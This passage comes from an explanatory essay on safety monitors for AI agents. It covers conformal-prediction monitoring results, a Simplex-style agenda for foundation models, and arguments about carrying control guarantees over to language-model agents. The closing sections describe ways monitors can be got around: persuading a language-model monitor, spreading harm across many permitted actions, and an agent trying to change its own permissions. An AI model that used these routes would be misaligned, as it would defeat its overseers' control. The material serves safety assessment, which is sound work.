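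An approved action can be unsafe only if the monitor has discarded the true world, which happens with probability at most α. If there is also a probability β that nobody proposed the true world, the limit becomes α + β.

Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with three to six worlds per episode and α at 5 per cent.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
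| Act on the best-supported world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Fall back when the best worlds conflict | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Falling back without checking made the agent much safer than acting on the best-supported world, but the agent abandoned more than half of its tasks. Adding checks recovered almost all of the abandoned tasks. Checking just one random world removed most of the unsafe actions, so much of the benefit came from checking anything at all before acting. Choosing the check carefully cut the remaining unsafe actions by almost half.

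The percentages of unsafe actions are shares of all episodes, including those in which the agent did nothing. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2 per cent of episodes, so about 5.3 per cent of its actions were unsafe, slightly more than the 5 per cent target. KnowNo's guarantee has the same weakness.

The result also depends on the true world being among those proposed. When Akewar and Ranjan left it out in about 10 per cent of episodes, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1 per cent. Calibration cannot correct this, because the monitor can only keep worlds that were proposed.

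Risk accumulates over long tasks. If an agent takes 20 separate actions and each has a 2.6 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is about 41 per cent. Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that calibrating each decision does not automatically protect a whole mission, and suggest dividing a total allowed risk among the actions. A total of 1 per cent over 20 actions leaves 0.05 per cent for each. Conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999 past cases in which the true world is known, and these cases have to resemble the new ones.

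The simulator contained no language model. Its checks always gave correct answers, its designers specified exactly which actions were safe in each world, and falling back did no harm. Akewar and Ranjan describe the experiment as a test of the mechanism and do not claim that deployed agents would do as well. The experiment supports checking facts before an irreversible action, but it does not show what to do when stopping is dangerous.

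### Simplex for foundation models

The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Simplex architecture to machines that use foundation models, which are large, multipurpose models trained on broad data. Its central idea is to separate a model's capability from its authority to control the machine. A foundation model may help a drone interpret a scene and plan a landing, but it controls the drone only while a monitor can confirm that the safety conditions hold. Otherwise a verified controller takes over, for example by hovering or aborting the landing.

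The monitor cannot apply a safety rule about pedestrians directly to millions of pixels, so Zheng and colleagues want the system to translate its sensor data into an explicit list of objects, positions and relations. Each entry should include an uncertainty estimate, and the system should report "unknown" when it cannot identify something. Engineers can then verify rules about the list without verifying the whole foundation model.

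This moves part of the problem to the translation. If the vision system labels a pedestrian as a road sign, the monitor may apply its verified rule correctly and still let the vehicle drive on. The agenda therefore calls for engineers to check each translation separately. It also proposes using tests near the safety boundary to set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes, but notes that these thresholds are not formal guarantees.

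The agenda draws on existing work but reports no trial of the complete design. It also concerns vehicles and robots, which can often hover or brake as a backup. It is less useful for an agent that works with contracts or medical records, because nobody has written a verified safe controller for that kind of work.

### The case for carrying the argument over

The control engineers' safeguard works with any main controller. This matters even more for a large language model than for a small learned controller, because the developer may replace the language model every few months.

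Software also allows forms of recovery that physical machines lack, such as restoring a folder from a copy. If an agent works on a copy and its changes take effect only after a check, it can make many mistakes without lasting harm. For such tasks, the set of recoverable states may be larger than for any vehicle.

A safe set can be useful even if it covers only some kinds of harm. A builder can define it as the states in which no file outside one folder has changed, or no more than a certain amount of money has left an account. Ordinary permissions can enforce both limits as hard advice, and an assessor can test them without determining the agent's goals or whether its reasoning is sound.

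### The case against

The inductive proof needs a safe set, a terminal region and a model that predicts what follows each action. For an open-ended task, all three may be missing. Nobody can simulate how a customer will respond to a misleading email over the following month, so a monitor can't establish that the state after sending it is recoverable. An agent can also do harm through a series of permitted actions. If the only limit is 500 dollars per payment, the agent can empty the account through repeated payments.

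Where no exact rule exists, developers may use a second language model as the monitor. But if the two models learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, and the learner's text may persuade the monitor. The claims about the monitor would then be in doubt, as would the claim that the learner cannot influence it. A mentor could fill some of the gaps, but the guarantees for learners that ask for help require assumptions that these agents do not meet.

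A capable agent also searches for ways to complete its task, and may find ones the designers never considered. A car's learner can only choose an acceleration, so the monitor can check every option. An agent that can write and run programs has far more options, including attempts to change its own permissions. Separate hardware and restricted access make such changes harder, but the assessor still has to look for every route by which the agent could reach the safeguard.

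The objections defeat a general claim that such an agent will do no harm, but they are much weaker against a claim that separate software can block specific effects. After checking the permissions and trying to get around them, an assessor could accept that a bookkeeping agent cannot transfer more than 500 dollars a day without a person's approval. The agent could still pay 500 dollars to the wrong supplier, and the builder would need other evidence to show how often that happens.
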